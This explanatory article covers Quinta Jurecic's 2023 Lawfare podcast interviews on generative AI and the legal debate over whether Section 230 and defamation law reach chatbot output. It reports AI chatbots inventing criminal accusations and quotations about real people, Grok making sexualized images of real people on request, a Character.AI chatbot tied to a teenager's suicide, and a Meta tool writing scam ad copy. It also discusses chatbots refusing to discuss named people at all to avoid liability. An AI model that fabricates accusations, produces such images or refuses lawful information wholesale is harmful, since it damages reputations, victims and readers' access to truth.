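# Quinta Jurecic on generative AI, chatbots and AI-generated speech

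## Quinta Jurecic's work on chatbots and the law behind it

Quinta Jurecic is an American journalist who, according to Seton Hall Law, writes about politics, democracy, the rule of law and the internet. She is a staff writer at The Atlantic. She was previously a senior editor at Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, and a fellow in governance studies at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that works with Lawfare's publisher.

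In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jurecic led or co-led four podcast interviews about generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, a kind of generative AI that developers train to predict text. When a model produces a false statement as if it were fact, the statement is called a hallucination. Some hallucinations are false claims that real people committed crimes. In the United States, whether anyone has to pay for the damage depends on defamation law and on Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from many lawsuits over what other people post.

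### The 2023 interviews

All four interviews were part of *Arbiters of Truth*, an occasional series on the Lawfare Podcast about what Lawfare called the information ecosystem. Other episodes listed on Lawfare's page for the series covered attempts to ban TikTok, Facebook's influence on the 2020 election, and "jawboning", informal pressure by government officials on platforms to take posts down. The series was mostly about social media, and its hosts first came to chatbots by asking whether a law that protects social media companies also protects the makers of ChatGPT.

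Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised that question during a Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about platform liability. Jurecic took it up on March 9, 2023, in Lawfare's *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?*, which she co-hosted with Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor and fellow Lawfare editor. Their guests, Matt Perault and Jess Miers, debated the question. Perault, who then ran a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina, had argued in Lawfare that the statute would not cover ChatGPT. Miers was a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

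Perault, a guest in the previous interview, co-hosted the next one with Jurecic. In *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (2023), released on May 2, they interviewed Ron Wyden, now a Democratic senator from Oregon, and Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, who together drafted Section 230. Both doubted that the law protects generative AI. Jurecic and Perault also hosted *Talking AI with Data and Society's Janet Haven* (2023) on October 5. Haven runs a nonprofit research institute and sat on a committee that advises the White House on AI. The conversation focused on how to weigh possible future catastrophe against harms AI may do in everyday life. On November 29, for *Will Generative AI Reshape Elections?* (2023), Jurecic and Eugenia Lostri, Lawfare's fellow in technology policy and law, interviewed Perault and his colleague Scott Babwah Brennen about their report on generative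 AI in political advertising.

Perault took part in all four episodes, twice as a guest and twice as a host, and Jurecic never hosted alone. This matters when quoting the episodes for her opinions, because a question may be her co-host's and an answer is nearly always a guest's.

Lawfare also released three AI episodes in 2023 that Jurecic did not host but that are easy to credit to her by mistake. Benjamin Wittes, the editor-in-chief, interviewed ChatGPT on February 1. Rozenshtein spoke with the law professor Eugene Volokh on April 26 in *Eugene Volokh on AI Libel* (Patja, Rozenshtein and Volokh, 2023), and he hosted an episode about negligence on June 23.

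The podcast feed can also cause confusion. It is now called Scaling Laws and is credited jointly to Lawfare and the University of Texas Law School, so Jurecic's 2023 interviews appear under the title of a show that did not yet exist when she recorded them. More recent episodes deal with AI directly. In *AI and Young Minds* (2025), for example, Rozenshtein, Renée DiResta and Miers discussed the risks that generative AI poses to children's mental health.

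### What Jurecic has said in her own voice

Jurecic has said little about generative AI in her own voice, at least in print. She appears not to have published an article on the subject at either Lawfare or The Atlantic. Lawfare released the four interviews as audio, each with a short written description that lists the guests and questions but includes almost nothing of what she thought of the answers. The October description includes a complaint about "less-than-informed takes" on whether AI is going to kill everyone, but it is unsigned and written as "we". For several years she was also a regular host of Rational Security, Lawfare's weekly conversation about national security news. The one-line summaries in Lawfare's *Latest in Rational Security* include no AI topics, though the panel could easily have discussed one.

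The fullest exception is *Democratic Backsliding and the Role of Technology* (2025), a panel Jurecic moderated at Fordham Law School on May 2, 2025, which Lawfare released a month later. She questioned three law professors, Orly Lobel, Aziz Huq and James Grimmelmann, and the journalist Joseph Cox. Democratic backsliding is the slow erosion of a country's democratic institutions. The panel took place early in the second Trump administration, when federal agencies were pooling databases to find people to deport.

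Her main contribution was to distinguish between two fears about technology. Stories about technological dystopia, she observed, usually imagine a system that finds the right person every time. In that spring's news she saw instead "an anxiety about technology that works poorly", in the hands of a state that was itself working poorly. Her first example was the deletion of foreign students' records from the government's visa database, sometimes over something as small as a traffic ticket and sometimes for no discernible reason. Her second was Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who was in El Salvador by mistake, though she granted that his case had less to do with technology. The randomness reminded her of Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil*, in which a typing error leads to one act of official cruelty after another. She then asked the panel how much it matters whether a backsliding government's technology is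 efficient or sloppy.

The replies suggest that sloppiness is less of a safeguard than one might hope. Huq argued that a government bent on mass deportation may count a larger number of deportations as a success whatever the error rate, and that people who believe the state can infer their private behavior will change that behavior even if the inferences are bad. Joseph Cox added that cleaning up the data could make things worse, because although bad data leads to wrongful deportations, good data lets the government deport far more people. Grimmelmann thought the chaos was deliberate.

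Jurecic's second point was about what she called state capacity. She said officials imagined one enormous dataset but had to cobble it together from many sources, and the government had too few people and too little data to carry out its plans. That pushed it toward private companies, even as Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was destroying capacity inside the agencies. She also argued that the idea that AI would make such projects possible was itself allowing some attempts to go ahead. This was her clearest claim about AI that day, and it concerns what officials believe AI can do more than what AI does. She said she could not tell whether the technology companies were driving the administration's authoritarian turn or serving it.

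The technology the panel discussed was mostly databases and the software that links them. None of the discussion was about chatbots' speech, and nobody suggested that a language model had picked out the students. Jurecic did not connect her worry about technology that works badly with hallucination.

### Section 230

Jurecic's first two AI interviews focused on Section 230, a law that grew out of two court rulings about early internet companies. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was not liable for a defamatory item it knew nothing about. Four years later a New York state court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, largely because it moderated its message boards. A company that moderated its site thus ran a greater legal risk than one that did not. Cox and Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse that, and Congress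 passed it in 1996.

Section 230's key sentence bars the law from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

Suppose a user of a neighborhood website falsely posts that Maria Lopez, who owns the local bakery, went to prison for fraud. Lopez can sue the user, but she cannot successfully sue the website over the post. Under the reading of the law that courts have followed since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), this is true even if she wrote to the website to explain the error and got no reply.

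The website's protection depends on the post being somebody else's. The statute calls that somebody an "information content provider", defined as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The words "in part" mean that two parties can both be responsible for the same sentence, and if the website is one of them, it loses its protection for that sentence.

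A broad reading of "developing" would cover nearly everything a website does, since even an empty text box helps a user write. Many courts therefore ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The best-known case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2008. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match people with housing. The court refused to protect the site for those questions and the matching based on them, because they contributed directly to the alleged discrimination, but it did protect the site for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

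Contribution in the everyday sense is not enough. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), another federal appeals court considered a gossip site whose operator chose which submissions to publish and added his own remarks. A jury had awarded $338,000 to a woman whom the site's users had defamed. The appeals court threw out the award, reasoning that choosing a post and commenting on it does not create what is defamatory in it.

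In a second version of the example, nobody has posted anything about Lopez. A visitor asks the website's own chatbot whether the bakery is any good, and the chatbot writes that its owner went to prison for fraud. The visitor made no accusation, so it is hard to say that "somebody else" provided the false sentence, and the company that built the chatbot looks like the obvious provider. Perault argued that ChatGPT is a co-creator, or material contributor, of its output, according to Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), which disagrees. A later Lawfare article draws a similar line for X, the social network, whose chatbot Grok replies to users in public: an image that a user makes elsewhere and uploads is ordinary third-party content, but a dispute over Grok's replies may concern the platform's own output.

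Some details can make the case harder to decide. An AI company might say that its chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed in any form before. Lopez could not use that argument if a blog had already accused Lopez of fraud and the chatbot repeated it. The case might also be harder if the visitor had asked for the lie. The law professor Mary Anne Franks, speaking to The Politic for *Undressed by Algorithm* about sexual images that Grok made at users' request, thought that the product's own contribution is enough to lose the protection even when a user makes the request.

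### Defamation

A company that loses Section 230's protection has not yet lost the lawsuit. Lopez must still prove defamation, or libel, as lawyers call it in written form. The rules vary somewhat by state, but in general she has to show four things:

- The statement was a false statement of fact about her. "Lopez went to prison" qualifies, and "Lopez bakes terrible bread" is an opinion.
- Someone communicated it to at least one other person. The visitor who read the chatbot's answer is enough. If Lopez had asked the question herself, and nobody else saw the reply, she would have no case.
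- It harmed her reputation. Courts often presume harm when the accusation is a serious crime.
- The defendant was at fault.

Chatbots cause the most trouble on the question of fault, and the degree of fault that Lopez must prove depends on who she is. As a private person, she will in most states need to show only negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. If she were a senator or a film star, she would need to show actual malice, a requirement that the Supreme Court set for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and soon extended to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it doesn't require spite. To have been reckless, the defendant must have actually had serious doubts about the truth and published anyway.

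If the user who posted about the bakery had found a court record for a different Maria Lopez and not checked the address, he would have been careless, and a jury could well find him negligent. But he would not have acted with actual malice, because he believed what he wrote. He would have acted with actual malice if he had suspected it was the wrong woman and posted anyway.

With the chatbot, negligence still makes sense as a question about whether the company tested the product, limited it and warned its users as a reasonable company would. Actual malice is harder to apply, because a court cannot question a language model about its doubts, and the engineers who built it had probably never heard of Maria Lopez. When Rozenshtein interviewed Volokh, they discussed what "malice" could mean for a language model. One way around the problem is to look for a time when someone at the company knew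 the accusation was false. A letter from Lopez pointing out the error would not help her sue the website over a user's post, but it could matter a good deal in a suit against the chatbot's company if the company read it and the chatbot kept repeating the accusation.

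## Whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes

Justice Gorsuch briefly raised the question of whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. The family of a woman who died in a terrorist attack wanted to hold Google liable for recommending Islamic State videos on YouTube, and Gorsuch was looking for the line between handling other people's content and making your own. He noted that Section 230 covers software that picks, chooses, analyzes or digests content, so a company has to do something beyond that to become a content provider. He gave the example of artificial intelligence, which "generates poetry, it generates polemics today" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He said such content is not protected, but only as an assumption ("let's assume that's right") leading to a question about YouTube. The Court then resolved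 the case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark has no legal force.

It did give Jurecic and Rozenshtein a subject for their March 9 episode. They asked Perault and Miers whether ChatGPT's output is third-party content, whether companies like OpenAI should be immune from liability for it and, as Lawfare put it, "why you might want to sue a chatbot in the first place". Perault thought the law did not protect chatbots, and he worried about the consequences.

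### Perault's argument

Courts ask three things when a company invokes Section 230: whether it runs an online service, whether the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether somebody else provided the content. Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, argued that chatbot companies will usually fail on the third. He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model that drafts text on a topic or summarizes search results had not developed that text at least "in part". By contrast, Twitter does not draft its users' tweets, and most Google results only point to existing pages.

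He thought the answer would vary by product. A court might well protect a company that uses a language model only to rank search results or to choose which passage of a page to highlight.

Much of the article is about the effects of liability. Perault accepted that liability would push engineers to design products that produce less harmful content. But if any prompt could lead to a lawsuit, he expected companies to restrict what their models discuss, admit only vetted users or pull out of some states, which would remove lawful speech along with unlawful speech. Google and Microsoft could pay the legal bills more easily than a startup.

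Perault considered two ways of amending Section 230. Congress could delete "in part" from the definition of a content provider, which would protect a chatbot answering a prompt but would also give every other platform more protection. Or it could exempt language models by name, which he thought too generous, because companies need some reason to avoid illegal output. He preferred a separate law that gave narrow immunity for about two years, with exceptions for cases such as active involvement in federal crimes, while researchers studied what the models were producing. He predicted that Congress would do none of this and would leave the courts to make the rules, which is roughly what has happened.

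### Miers's reply, and her later change of mind

Miers answered Perault in the Techdirt article defending protection for ChatGPT, arguing that generative AI was not legally exceptional. Courts had already protected search engines for text their software assembles, including the suggestions that appear as a user types. Her most useful precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. Google's software had trimmed a legal digest for a search snippet so that Colin O'Kroley's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case. A federal appeals court protected Google, even though its software had arguably created the misleading impression.

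She also compared ChatGPT to the open comments box in the *Roommates.com* case. Nothing about ChatGPT encourages users to ask for unlawful material, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse many such requests. She accepted that OpenAI would probably lose its protection if it hard-coded unlawful answers.

All of this requires somebody other than OpenAI to be the source of the output. Miers suggested either the user or the people who wrote the web pages on which OpenAI trained the model. In a comment under her own article, she conceded that the argument for the writers, that a chatbot remixes existing content, wasn't the strongest, and said that she would rest the case on the user who writes the prompt. That works well enough when the user asks for a lie, but badly when a visitor asks only whether Maria Lopez's bakery is any good and the chatbot adds the prison sentence itself.

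Miers's main policy concern was independent developers, who could not afford the lawsuits that Section 230 normally stops early. She warned that people could bait a chatbot into an unlawful answer and then sue over it. She also thought that removing immunity could discourage companies from building guardrails. Perault predicted nearly the opposite, and he seems more likely to be right. Before 1996 a website could hope to escape liability by not looking at its users' posts, but a company that is liable for what its own product writes gains little by checking it less.

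Miers no longer holds her 2023 view of the law, and her position is now close to Perault's from that year. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quoted her as saying that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" but express their developers' editorial framing. Miers said this makes companies at least partial creators of the output, so Section 230 does not protect them. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

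The participants' jobs have changed too. When Miers argued for immunity in 2023, she worked for the industry group Chamber of Progress, and she had previously worked at Google, according to Stanford Law School's *Jess Miers*. She now teaches law at the University of Akron and no longer defends immunity. Perault left a university center to become head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Rozenshtein is on leave from the University of Minnesota and works at Anthropic, according to a later copy of the episode's page on Lawfare.

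### What the statute's authors thought

Jurecic and colleagues reported that Cox and Wyden shared Perault's doubts when he and Jurecic interviewed them on May 2. Cox explained his reasoning to The Washington Post the same year, in remarks that Brown quotes. He said that to be immune, a service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content", and concluded that when ChatGPT creates something illegal, Section 230 "will not be a defense".

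How much weight this deserves is debatable. Judges interpret the words that Congress passed, and two drafters' opinions 27 years later do not bind them. Cox's version is also stricter than the material contribution test. Still, Cox and Wyden have spent decades defending Section 230, and they would probably be the most inclined to extend it to a new technology. OpenAI did not seem eager to rely on it either. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing something similar two weeks after the episode, or at least appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on the law.

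### Three things a chatbot might write about Maria Lopez

Suppose first that a blogger falsely writes that Lopez went to prison for fraud, and the chatbot quotes the sentence accurately and links to the blog. The company has a good claim to protection, because everything unlawful in the answer came from the blogger. Eric Schnapper, the lawyer who argued against Google in *Gonzalez*, conceded to the justices that a search engine is not liable when a snippet it copied from a web page calls John Doe a shoplifter, because it didn't write the snippet.

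Now suppose that a newspaper has reported, correctly, that Lopez testified against her former accountant, who went to prison for fraud. The chatbot summarizes the article and writes that Lopez went to prison. Nearly everything in the summary has a source, but the material contribution test concerns the part that makes the statement unlawful, which is the chatbot's mistake. The company would probably lose. It could cite *O'Kroley* and point out that Section 230 expressly mentions software that digests content, but Google's software had only cut and arranged other people's words, whereas the chatbot composed a new sentence. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had faithfully paraphrased a defamatory article, because the accusation would then be the newspaper's and only the wording would be new. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described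 AI tools that summarize or transform content as an issue no court had decided.

In the last case, nobody has ever accused Lopez of anything, and the chatbot invents the conviction. The company's claim to Section 230 protection is weakest here, and the most closely related court ruling weighs against it.

That ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram ads to lure people into buying a nearly worthless Chinese stock, and the victims sued Meta, whose advertising tools include one that uses generative AI to rewrite ads. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), in The Volokh Conspiracy, includes long extracts describing how a Reuters journalist tested the tool by requesting an ad that asked whether people were interested in 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that and added lines about escaping a life lived "paycheck to paycheck" with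 a "proven system". Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". If he is right, the person who writes a prompt is not automatically the sole author of the answer, contrary to the argument Miers had thought strongest.

On the same day, Seeborg ruled for Meta under Section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a nearly identical case in which the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. In a 2026 blog post, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that *Bouck* could mean that the law protects verbatim copying by a model but not anything new that it writes.

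*Bouck* is weaker authority than this suggests. It is one trial judge's ruling on advertisements, and he had to assume that the victims' allegations were true. He dismissed the case in June because the victims, by arguing that Meta had helped make the false statements, had turned their suit into a securities fraud complaint. A federal statute bars bringing such complaints under state law. No one established what Meta's software had written. An earlier ruling from the same federal district, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), also left Meta's role in creating scam ads as a factual dispute.

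### Whether Congress should write a carve-out

If Section 230 covered a chatbot's fabrications, Lopez could sue neither the company nor a user, a problem that supporters of immunity have to answer. Volokh, whom Brown quotes, observed that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, agreed with Perault that the statute doesn't protect language models but, unlike him, opposed extending it to them. It argued that companies should generally pay for the harm they cause and that nobody had yet justified an exception for this industry.

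In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an amendment that would have removed Section 230's protection from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Congress did not pass it. Brown thought a blanket exclusion would be a big mistake because so much depends on the application, the user's role and the developer's precautions.

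If Perault and Cox are right, the bill would have changed little when a chatbot invents a crime, because Section 230 already doesn't protect that output. It could have mattered much more for a chatbot that accurately quotes a web page, or for a platform that uses AI to filter what its users post. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform does not lose its protection by moderating content with AI. An exception for any "use" of generative AI might undo that.

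Jurecic had studied an exception to Section 230 before ChatGPT existed. Her 2022 Brookings paper, *The politics of Section 230 reform*, examines FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed protection from websites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. The Senate passed it 97 to 2, with Wyden voting against it. Its sponsors called it narrow, but it did not define terms such as "facilitate," so companies could not tell what it covered. Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote. Cloudflare, which provides technical services to websites, dropped a social network that sex workers had set up for themselves.

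Jurecic found few benefits to offset these losses. Federal prosecutors already had charges that worked, so they rarely used the new one the law created. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could identify only two cases in which they had. Sex workers who could no longer advertise or screen clients online moved to the street. San Antonio's prostitution arrests from March to August 2018 were 58% higher than in the same months of 2017, and in one advocacy group's survey, 60% of respondents said FOSTA had led them to take less safe clients.

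FOSTA did not cause all of this. As Jurecic points out, the government used older criminal laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, days before FOSTA took effect. It is hard to separate the effects of the seizure and the law in arrest figures or surveys. The evidence from Craigslist and Cloudflare is better because both companies named FOSTA as a reason for what they did.

Jurecic concluded that Section 230 is "a sensitive dial", on which small adjustments can have large and unexpected effects. She favored modest changes to the law, more data before Congress acts, and attention to the difference between Facebook and a neighborhood blog. Some of her concerns also apply to a badly worded AI bill, especially the worry about small companies, which Perault and Miers share. But FOSTA made websites liable for other people's ads, and a website can respond by closing its ads section.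 A company whose chatbot makes up a crime is answering for its own product, which it may be able to fix. The study came out a year before the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so it is not Jurecic's verdict on that bill.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known chatbot lawsuit of these years followed the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the product was defective and that the company had engineered her son's dependence on it. Such a claim concerns how the company designed the chatbot, so it does not obviously treat the company as a publisher of anyone's words.

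Character sought to have the case dismissed on First Amendment grounds, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The judge refused in 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The free speech group FIRE criticized her analysis on this point as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The judge also found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care, given the foreseeable risks of a chatbot that imitates a person. The law firm Quinn Emanuel stresses this finding in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) and observes that many early chatbot suits rest on theories that don't depend on Section 230.

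The parties agreed to settle on January 7, 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four similar cases, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. In *Human Problems* (2026), Miers and three other law professors called tort claims of this kind a stretch, because suicide has many overlapping causes and the law requires a close connection between a company's conduct and the injury. Their objection did not rely on Section 230.

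### Grok's sexualized images

Section 230 is harder to avoid in the dispute over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In late December 2025, users found that they could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and have it remove the person's clothes from the image. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualized images in 11 days (Fortune, 2026). In January, Wyden extended his view from the 2023 interview to pictures, saying that Section 230 does not protect AI companies for what their chatbots generate.

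Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI that month over images of herself. She argues in her complaint that Section 230 is no defense because what Grok generates and publishes "is xAI's own creation", The Verge Today (2026) reported. She also alleges that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed, so a court could rule for her without deciding who authored the images. Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued in California over sexual images made from photographs of them. Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that their case could test Section 230's boundaries. Much of the dispute so far has been over where the cases should be heard. xAI has asked to move a proposed class action from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

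The user plays a much larger part in producing these images than in Lopez's case. He chooses the victim and asks for exactly what he gets. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, that would not protect xAI, because Grok still makes the picture, but it makes Miers's old argument stronger than it would be for a falsehood that nobody requested.

Congress has meanwhile passed a law that avoids the question. The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions, so a prosecutor can charge the person who posts an image without settling whether he or the AI company created it. The removal duty likewise depends on whether a platform hosts the image, not on who created it. Miers objected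 in July 2025 that the Act has no express exception for satire and might cover an episode of *South Park* in which a deepfaked Donald Trump walks naked through a desert.

A Minnesota law enacted in May 2026 regulates the tool itself, letting the state fine companies whose technology makes nude images of real people. xAI sued to stop the law a few days before it was due to take effect. In September, Judge Donovan Frank let the state enforce it while the case continues (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). He reasoned in part that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

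## False statements by chatbots and the law of defamation

The description of Jurecic's March 2023 episode included the question of why anyone would want to sue a chatbot. By the end of April, Brian Hood, the mayor of a town outside Melbourne, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT wrongly named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

Patja and colleagues used the mayor's threat to introduce Rozenshtein's interview with Eugene Volokh. *Arbiters of Truth* covered libel mainly in that interview, which Jurecic did not host.

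Volokh told CJR, a magazine about journalism, that he became interested in the subject in March 2023, when he asked ChatGPT about people in the news. It wrote that a public figure he identifies only as R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, citing a quotation it had invented and attributed to Reuters. It also accused several law professors of sexual harassment. Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023), a law journal article, analyzes the legal consequences, and he discussed them again in a Lawfare interview, Frazier and Volokh's *Navigating Libel and Liability in the AI Age* (2025).

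### Volokh's argument

Volokh briefly addresses Section 230, rejecting the argument that a chatbot only remixes its training data. In most of these cases, he writes, the accusation doesn't appear in the data, a problem he calls "gold in, garbage out".

AI companies warn that their products make mistakes, and a user who accepts the terms of service may give up some of her own rights. But Maria Lopez has not accepted those terms. The warning also doesn't undo the damage, because an employer who thinks an accusation has a 60% chance of being true may hire somebody else. Most American courts hold people liable for repeating a false rumor even if they say it is only a rumor, and Volokh thinks the same principle applies to AI companies' disclaimers.

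He accepts that a disclaimer would work if it told readers the output was fiction, like the answers of a Magic 8 Ball. But AI companies can hardly say that when they advertise their models' exam scores and search engines now put AI answers above the results. A company that promotes its product as reliable enough to use will have trouble persuading a court that no sensible person would believe its output.

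Volokh thinks the hardest element is the defendant's state of mind. In Volokh's *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) he argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, with the same exception for defamation. If so, public figures who sue AI companies must prove actual malice, as they would against a newspaper. (A court that shared the *Garcia* judge's doubts about whether a model's output is speech might not give the companies that protection.)

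Volokh looks for malice in the people who run the model. At first, nobody at OpenAI knows what ChatGPT is writing about R.R. But if R.R. sends the company a printout of the accusation and records that disprove it, and ChatGPT then repeats the accusation, the company is publishing something its staff know is false.

Volokh's example is Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert who sued Microsoft because its software had merged him with a man of the same name who got 18 years in prison for levying war against the United States. The two men had separate Wikipedia entries, so Microsoft could easily have confirmed the mistake. Volokh has heard that it is very difficult to retrain a model to stop making one false claim. He instead suggests an ordinary filter that would check each answer against a list of reported falsehoods and withhold any passage that put Battle's name beside the crime. Battle's suit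 went to arbitration, so it is unlikely to produce a precedent.

A private person who can prove an actual loss can take the easier route of suing for negligence, which Volokh compares to product liability. A pedestrian hit by a Waymo would sue Google and try to show that a better design would have recognized her, rather than that the car itself was careless. Similarly, a plaintiff suing a chatbot company would look for a fairly cheap precaution that the company failed to take.

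One possible safeguard is for the software to check that a quotation exists before putting quotation marks around it. That would have caught the Reuters quotation about R.R. By 2025 Volokh was seeing fewer invented quotations, though ChatGPT had recently given him and a student the right answer to a legal question and cited the right case, but invented a quotation from it. He doubts that jurors will believe a company that boasts about its model's bar exam results and then says that looking up a quotation is too difficult.

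### Objections to liability

The most obvious objection is that a model cannot know or doubt anything. *Large Libel Models* doesn't depend on the idea that it can, and neither does *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2023), another law journal article, which uses words such as "lie" but denies that AI acts consciously or with purpose. OpenAI has made a better version of the objection, arguing that no human being can monitor a chatbot's answers in real time. That defense is strong the first time a chatbot invents something about a senator, but much weaker the hundredth time if the senator has complained. In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, Wang and Musser warned that the argument would leave people with no remedy even when a company knows that its product keeps repeating the same false accusation. They were writing about a New York University law clinic's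 brief in radio host Mark Walters's case against OpenAI.

Over-blocking is a more serious worry, and Volokh explains why when he describes the purpose of Section 230. If websites were liable for posts once somebody complained, they would delete nearly anything that drew a complaint, because they can't tell who is right and a lawsuit costs far more than a post is worth. Volokh's rule would put chatbot companies in a similar position. Suppose a rival of Lopez's really did go to prison for fraud, and writes to the company to deny it. His denial alone shouldn't be enough to prove actual malice, so the company could ignore him. But blocking his name would be cheaper and safer, and then customers would miss true and useful information about him.

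Volokh concedes that this is a chilling effect. He had seen reports of chatbots that refuse to answer any question about certain people, and he called that a "1.0 version" of the control he wants. Readers lose very little when a chatbot withholds one accusation about a man, especially if they can still find the court record elsewhere. They lose much more when it refuses to discuss him at all, and companies have little financial reason to build a filter that blocks only the accusation.

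Volokh accepts in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that allowing these claims will also burden companies with more lawsuits, "sound or not", and that jurors will have to decide technical disputes about design that they are poorly equipped to judge. He shares Perault's and Miers's worry that investors may avoid startups. But he points out that lawmakers who want to protect an industry usually limit its liability rather than abolish it. Some states cap malpractice awards, for example, and the liability of nuclear plant operators is also capped. He says nobody proposes immunity from lawsuits over injuries caused by self-driving cars.

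### *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI won the first American ruling on the merits of such a claim, in a case with unusually bad facts for the plaintiff. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. When he then pasted in a link to the complaint, ChatGPT answered that it had no access to the internet. Riehl tried the link twice more. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the Washington think tank AEI, those attempts eventually led ChatGPT to claim that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

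Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or chief financial officer, though ChatGPT claimed he had, and nobody had accused him of anything. His lawyer's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) adds that ChatGPT supplied the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had its press release about the real lawsuit. He knew within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

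Walters sued in June 2023. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling for it without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, none of which was Section 230.

First, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's answer as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if one could reasonably understand it that way. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the foundation filed its complaint. OpenAI had warned him about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT produced what the order calls "flat-out fictional responses".

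How far this reasoning goes depends on which of those facts mattered most. A visitor who asks a chatbot about Lopez's bakery has probably seen the standard disclaimer, but he has no press release to compare with the answer and no reason to be suspicious. If the disclaimer is enough by itself, this kind of lawsuit is finished, as Goldman observed in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Volokh's point about rumors is a good reason not to read the ruling so broadly. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, added that the assumption behind the ruling will be harder to defend as people trust chatbots more.

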